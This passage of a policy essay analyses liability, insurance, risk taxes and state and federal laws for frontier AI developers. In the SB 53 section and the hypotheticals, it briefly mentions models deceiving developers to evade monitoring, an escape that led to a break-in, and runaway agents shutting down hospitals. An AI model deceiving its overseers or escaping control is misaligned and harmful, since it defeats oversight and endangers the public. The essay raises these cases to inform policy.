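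Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. That would spare small developers with harmless products from paying for cover they don't need. The insurance would also make the punitive damages more effective. A developer that can pay only $5 billion bears the whole risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe only if there are at least 199 near misses for each catastrophe. With another $20 billion of cover, 39 would be enough. However, California and New York do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change the rule first.

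If the required cover rises with capability, someone has to measure capability. Developers run most of the tests, and this rule would give them another reason not to look very hard for dangers. An independent tester could reduce this problem.

### The market in 2026

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers applied during the year to exclude AI from business policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI came into use in January, and in July the body that drafts these clauses was working on another for AI agents. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim over the “actual or alleged use” of AI.

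Some of this is precautionary. AIG, for instance, has obtained permission to exclude generative AI but says it has no plans to do so. Ordinary liability policies still generally cover injuries and property damage caused by a faulty AI system. Many older policies don't mention AI, so insurers may owe money for risks they never priced. A July report by AIUC, which researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write, put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category.

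A few specialist policies have appeared. Munich Re pays out if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for errors and poor performance, and AIUC up to $50 million. Those sums may suit a business that uses a chatbot, but they are tiny for a frontier developer, which would need 400 of the larger policies to reach $20 billion of cover.

CSIS accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance and wants the government to supply what that market lacked. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent organisations to check companies' claims about their safeguards. It worries mainly that businesses without cover will avoid AI, so it would count wider cover as a success even if accidents did not become rarer.

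Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance on the nuclear model. CSIS objects that a reactor accident happens at one known place, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This objection matters most for insuring the businesses that use AI. A mandate for the few companies that train frontier models would cover even fewer companies than Price-Anderson does.

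### Losses too large to insure

Insurers can cover large losses cheaply if the losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and $200 million would be enough in more than 99.8% of years.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and would suffer the loss together. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it needs about $10 billion in reserve for the year when they all claim at once. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs $500 million a year. Premiums then have to total $600 million, six times the expected loss, and many customers will refuse to pay that much.

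Insurers can be unable to cover a catastrophic loss even when they know how likely it is. A start-up with $5 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance, which Trout thinks is about the most a company can buy, could pay 2.5% of a $1 trillion loss. In the case of the $16 trillion disaster described earlier, the precaution that reduced expected harm by $800 million a year would reduce the expected losses of the start-up and its insurer by a combined $1.25 million a year.

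An insurer can still reduce the risk of a catastrophic accident indirectly, by requiring safeguards against smaller accidents that also help against larger ones. The threat of damages can have the same indirect effect.

Governments have often backed insurance when private capacity ran out. The United States has done so for terrorism since 2002, and Britain since 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove insurers out of the market. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar program for AI, in which the government would pay part of the largest losses once the industry had paid a set amount.

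Government backing can make developers less careful, depending on who would otherwise have paid. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, an expected harm of $100 million a year. The table shows how much of this expected harm the developer would pay for, in premiums and damages, if the insurer charges a fair price.

| Arrangement | Start-up with $5 billion | Developer with $200 billion |
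|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion policy, developer liable for the rest | $25 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion policy, government pays the rest | $20 million | $20 million |

If the government takes over everything above $20 billion, as Price-Anderson's cap might lead it to do after a nuclear accident, the rich developer bears a fifth of what it did before. The start-up bears more than it did without insurance, though slightly less than if it had stayed liable for the excess. A government that wants to compensate victims without relieving the developer can pay only the damages still unpaid after the developer has lost everything. Ministers may find that hard to stick to when the developer employs thousands of people and runs systems that hospitals and banks rely on. A developer that expects to be rescued has less to fear from an accident, regardless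 of its legal liability.

The government could charge developers for its backing. A flat fee would repeat the mistake of the fuel-tank funds, which charged the owner of a rusting tank the same as the owner of a new one. Charging less to developers who take more care would be better, but to set such a fee, officials would need the information about the models that insurers say they lack.

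## What other rules can work alongside liability?

Governments can require companies to take precautions and still hold them liable for harm. Factories and airlines, for example, face both safety rules and lawsuits. In Shavell's companion model, described earlier, combining the two often works best.

Suppose a storage site can take a basic precaution that costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6%. An advanced precaution costs a further $30,000 and cuts the chance to 0.2%. An accident would do $6 million of harm at a safer site and $10 million at a dangerous one, so the advanced precaution is worth taking only at dangerous sites. The regulator cannot tell which sites are dangerous. Some companies can pay for any accident, while others have only $4 million. The table shows the harm prevented each year minus the cost of care, for one site of each kind.

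| Rule | Safer site, rich company | Safer site, poor company | Dangerous site, rich company | Dangerous site, poor company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | $4,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $34,000 |
| Basic precaution required, no liability | $4,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $48,000 |
| Both precautions required, no liability | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $56,000 |
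| Basic precaution required, strict liability | $4,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $58,000 |

The regulator should require both precautions if there is no liability, but only the basic one if there is, because the rich company with the dangerous site will then add the other by itself.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason for using both liability and regulation. Even a company that can pay in full may take the wrong amount of care if it can't predict what a court will count as negligent. At the original storage site, a $50,000 precaution reduces expected harm from $100,000 to $40,000. Suppose the company thinks a court would blame it for 60% of accidents if it skipped the precaution, and for 30% if it took it. Skipping the precaution would cost the company $60,000 in expected damages. Taking it would cost $62,000,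 including $12,000 in expected damages, so the company skips it.

Uncertainty can also make a company too careful. Suppose a further $30,000 precaution would prevent only $20,000 of harm, but the company sees a 90% chance that a court would call it negligent without it. The precaution then saves $36,000 in expected damages, so the company takes it. A safety rule can correct too little care by requiring the worthwhile precaution, but it can correct too much care only if courts accept that a company which followed the rule did enough.

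### Licences, bonds, funds, wider liability and taxes

A safety standard requires particular precautions, and a licence goes further by requiring the company to get approval before it starts. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety, partly because of reports of nerve damage. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects when she asked for more evidence, but the company could not sell the drug until she was satisfied, and it never went on general sale in the United States. One weakness of licensing is that officials have limited knowledge. Another is that the public is more likely to blame them for approving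 a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

Like the Texas oil operators, American coal companies must post bonds before surface mining, and regulators release the bonds as the companies restore the land. Bonds suit a delayed cost that is nearly certain and easy to estimate, but they are a poor way to prepare for a rare disaster because the money would sit idle for centuries. Regulators can also accept bonds that are worth little. Some states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up, and when Peabody, Arch and Alpha went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion in these self-bonds.

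An industry can also pay into a fund that covers harm when the party responsible has disappeared. The Superfund law of 1980 taxed crude oil and chemicals to clean up toxic sites where nobody else could pay. Congress let the taxes expire in 1995, and the money had run out by about 2003. General taxpayers then paid much of the cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. Such a fund does little to deter harm, because careful and careless chemical companies pay the same tax per ton.

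Another option is to hold someone with more money than the injurer liable for the harm. Shavell explains that this works when the richer party can influence the risk, as when a lender can refuse money to a dangerous borrower. Under strict liability, the storage company with $6 million skipped the $50,000 precaution because it saved only $36,000 in expected damages. If its lender had to pay the remaining $4 million after an accident, the precaution would save the lender another $24,000, bringing the total savings to $60,000, and the lender could insist on it.

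Lenders that face liability may avoid risky borrowers. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a bank could owe Superfund clean-up costs if it was in a position to influence how a borrower handled its waste. Banks became reluctant to lend to businesses that handled hazardous waste, and in 1996 Congress protected lenders that take no part in management. Shareholders can also be made liable. Until the 1930s, if a bank failed, shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again. The economist Richard Grossman found in 2001 that banks under this rule took fewer risks in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress.

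The obvious candidates for sharing liability with frontier AI developers are the technology companies that have invested in them, such as Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Holding these investors liable would make much more money available to pay a judgment, but still far too little to cover a $16 trillion disaster.

A tax on risk could encourage precautions even against a loss of that size. Each year the company pays a tax equal to the expected harm, whether or not an accident happens. Shavell points out that many companies can afford this even when they could never pay for the accident. The storage company with $2 million would owe $100,000 a year without the precaution and $40,000 with it, so it would buy the precaution. A developer whose models had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster would owe $1.6 billion a year. The $100 million precaution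 that halves the chance would save the developer $800 million in tax, whereas under liability it would save only $10 million in expected damages. The tax would also appear in every year's accounts, so a manager who expects to leave in five years would notice it.

Governments rarely tax risk in this way, and they need a credible measure of the risk to do it. Since 2013 Denmark has taxed pesticides according to their likely harm to health and the environment. Sales of the more harmful ones fell sharply, although farmers had stocked up before the change, which exaggerated the fall. Officials can score a pesticide from laboratory tests, but nobody has an equivalent score for an AI model. The two hypothetical experts who put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million would set the tax at $1 billion and $100,000 respectively.

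| Tool | Rare harm | Delayed harm | Harm too large to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and licences | Helps if officials understand the risk | Helps | Helps |
| Bonds | Too expensive | Helps | Helps up to the size of the bond |
| Industry funds | Little effect on care | Pays later victims | Pays victims until the fund runs out |
| Wider liability | Little effect | Helps if the richer party outlasts the injurer | Helps up to that party's assets |
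| Risk taxes | Helps if officials can estimate the risk | Helps | Helps |

Standards and taxes cover the most ground, but both depend on what officials know.

### California's transparency law

So far, American states have mostly asked AI developers for information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but the law does not specify how safe the model must be.

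A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The penalty would not persuade a developer to delay a release if a month's delay would cost $560 million, as in the earlier example.

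The cap applies only to penalties under SB 53, not to damages in a tort suit. SB 53 might also help claimants, because California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. Courts have not settled whether that presumption would apply to a developer that departed from its own framework. If it did, the departure could cost the developer far more than $1 million.

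SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Legislators narrowed this duty before the bill passed, and most categories now cover only incidents that caused harm. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to evade its developer's monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in only if it fit that exception, so the state may never learn of many of the near misses that would reveal most about the danger.

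SB 53 followed SB 1047, a California bill centred on liability that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Schwarcz and Wolff favour SB 53's approach but concede that regulators, like insurers, do not know which safeguards to require. They expect the incident reports it requires to build up the evidence that both groups lack, but the law's narrow definition of an incident makes this harder.

### Immunity for publishing a safety plan

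SB 53 adds duties without changing liability, whereas an Illinois bill would have limited developers' liability in exchange for new duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also called SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before releasing the model.

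Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore probably not cover the criminal who used a model to attack fifty hospitals, because a person directed the attack. It would cover a developer whose agents escaped through carelessness and shut down the hospitals themselves, if enough patients died.

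Oddly, under the threshold, a developer could owe the full amount if its runaway agents carelessly did $900 million of damage, but nothing if they did $1.1 billion.

The bill requires little in exchange. The protocol must describe the developer's tests and safeguards, but no official has to approve them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's rules or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, which would not have to pass. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Weil calling the approach "pretty indefensible" and the law professor Anat Lior saying that it sets the bar very low.

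The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it missed its last deadline and went back to the Senate's assignments committee on 22 May 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Bill Cunningham, had said sweeping relief from liability was highly unlikely to survive.

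In July, Illinois followed California and New York in enacting an AI safety law, SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of these state laws to require yearly independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028 and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act gives victims no new right to sue, but states that it does not limit their existing rights. The auditors check whether a developer meets its own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes, so a developer with undemanding standards could pass.

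### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more demanding exchange. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model. In the hospital example, the families could not sue a certified developer over the criminal's attack. The protection would not apply if the developer's own agents escaped during testing, because no customer would have misused the model.

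Ball thinks a single government agency would adapt too slowly to AI, and wants the private bodies to compete on cost and method. He wants them to examine the whole company, including its internal research, because developers change their models too often for rules that apply to one model at a time to work.

Competition could also favour the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later failed. The banks that created those investments paid the agencies and could take their business elsewhere. Ball includes safeguards against this problem. SB 315 partly addresses it by forbidding developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

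As of late 2026, no state appears to have adopted Ball's exchange. Virginia considered licensing private verifiers but chose a study instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### Would federal law override state liability?

Congress could change all of this by overriding state law with federal law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House revived the effort in March 2026, asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Its proposal would have let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

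The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum says that California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois would probably be the laws most affected. General laws, including ordinary negligence law, would survive, so victims could still sue, though they might lose the chance to cite a breach of SB 53. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, so federal officials might hear of near misses that California officials do not.

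In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The effect on tort suits would depend on whether victims could sue for breach of the new duty and whether the override of "state AI laws" extended to court rulings. A House Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by late 2026, so state tort law still applies to frontier developers.

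### Is immunity a fair price for better safety rules?

The case for such exchanges starts with the weaknesses of litigation. A developer that follows every published rule can still lose before a jury that knows harm occurred, and in Kolstad and colleagues' model, such uncertainty can lead to wasteful precautions. Litigation is also expensive, as the asbestos cases showed. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois legislators that a patchwork of state requirements could create friction without improving safety much. If the rules are voluntary, as in Ball's plan, developers also need some reason to accept them.

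The main argument against giving companies immunity for following a rule is that they would have no legal reason to do more than the rule demands. Suppose a developer that could pay $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. For $4 million a year, it could look for dangerous behaviour that its published protocol does not cover, and fixing what it found would halve the chance. The search would save it $10 million a year in expected damages if it expected to pay for the disaster, but nothing if it had immunity. SB 3444 would not protect a developer that found the danger and recklessly ignored it, so a developer would be legally safer if it didn't look.

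This loss matters most when developers know more than regulators, as they usually do with a new model. According to PPC Land, Weil told Politico that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no such consensus about AI. American reactor owners have capped liability, but they also have to satisfy a regulator with decades of experience.

Immunity weakens deterrence less when the developer could never have paid for the harm. For the $16 trillion disaster, even a modest safety rule could reduce the risk more than the right to sue. But SB 3444's immunity would start at $1 billion in harm, and the largest developers could pay many times that amount, so the bill would remove liability where it can still deter them.

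One compromise courts already use is to treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. US law on medical products includes both approaches. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred most state tort claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection keep her award against a drug maker, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. The Court reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks emerge after sales begin. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which people use in ways that no pre-release test anticipated.

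A legislature could also withhold immunity from companies that hide what they know. From 1996 until its repeal took effect in 2024, a Michigan law gave makers of FDA-approved drugs immunity unless they had deceived the FDA. But a federal appeals court held in 2004 that patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found the deception. An agency that has been deceived often does not know it, so an AI developer's immunity would need an exception that victims could prove themselves, using the developer's internal records.
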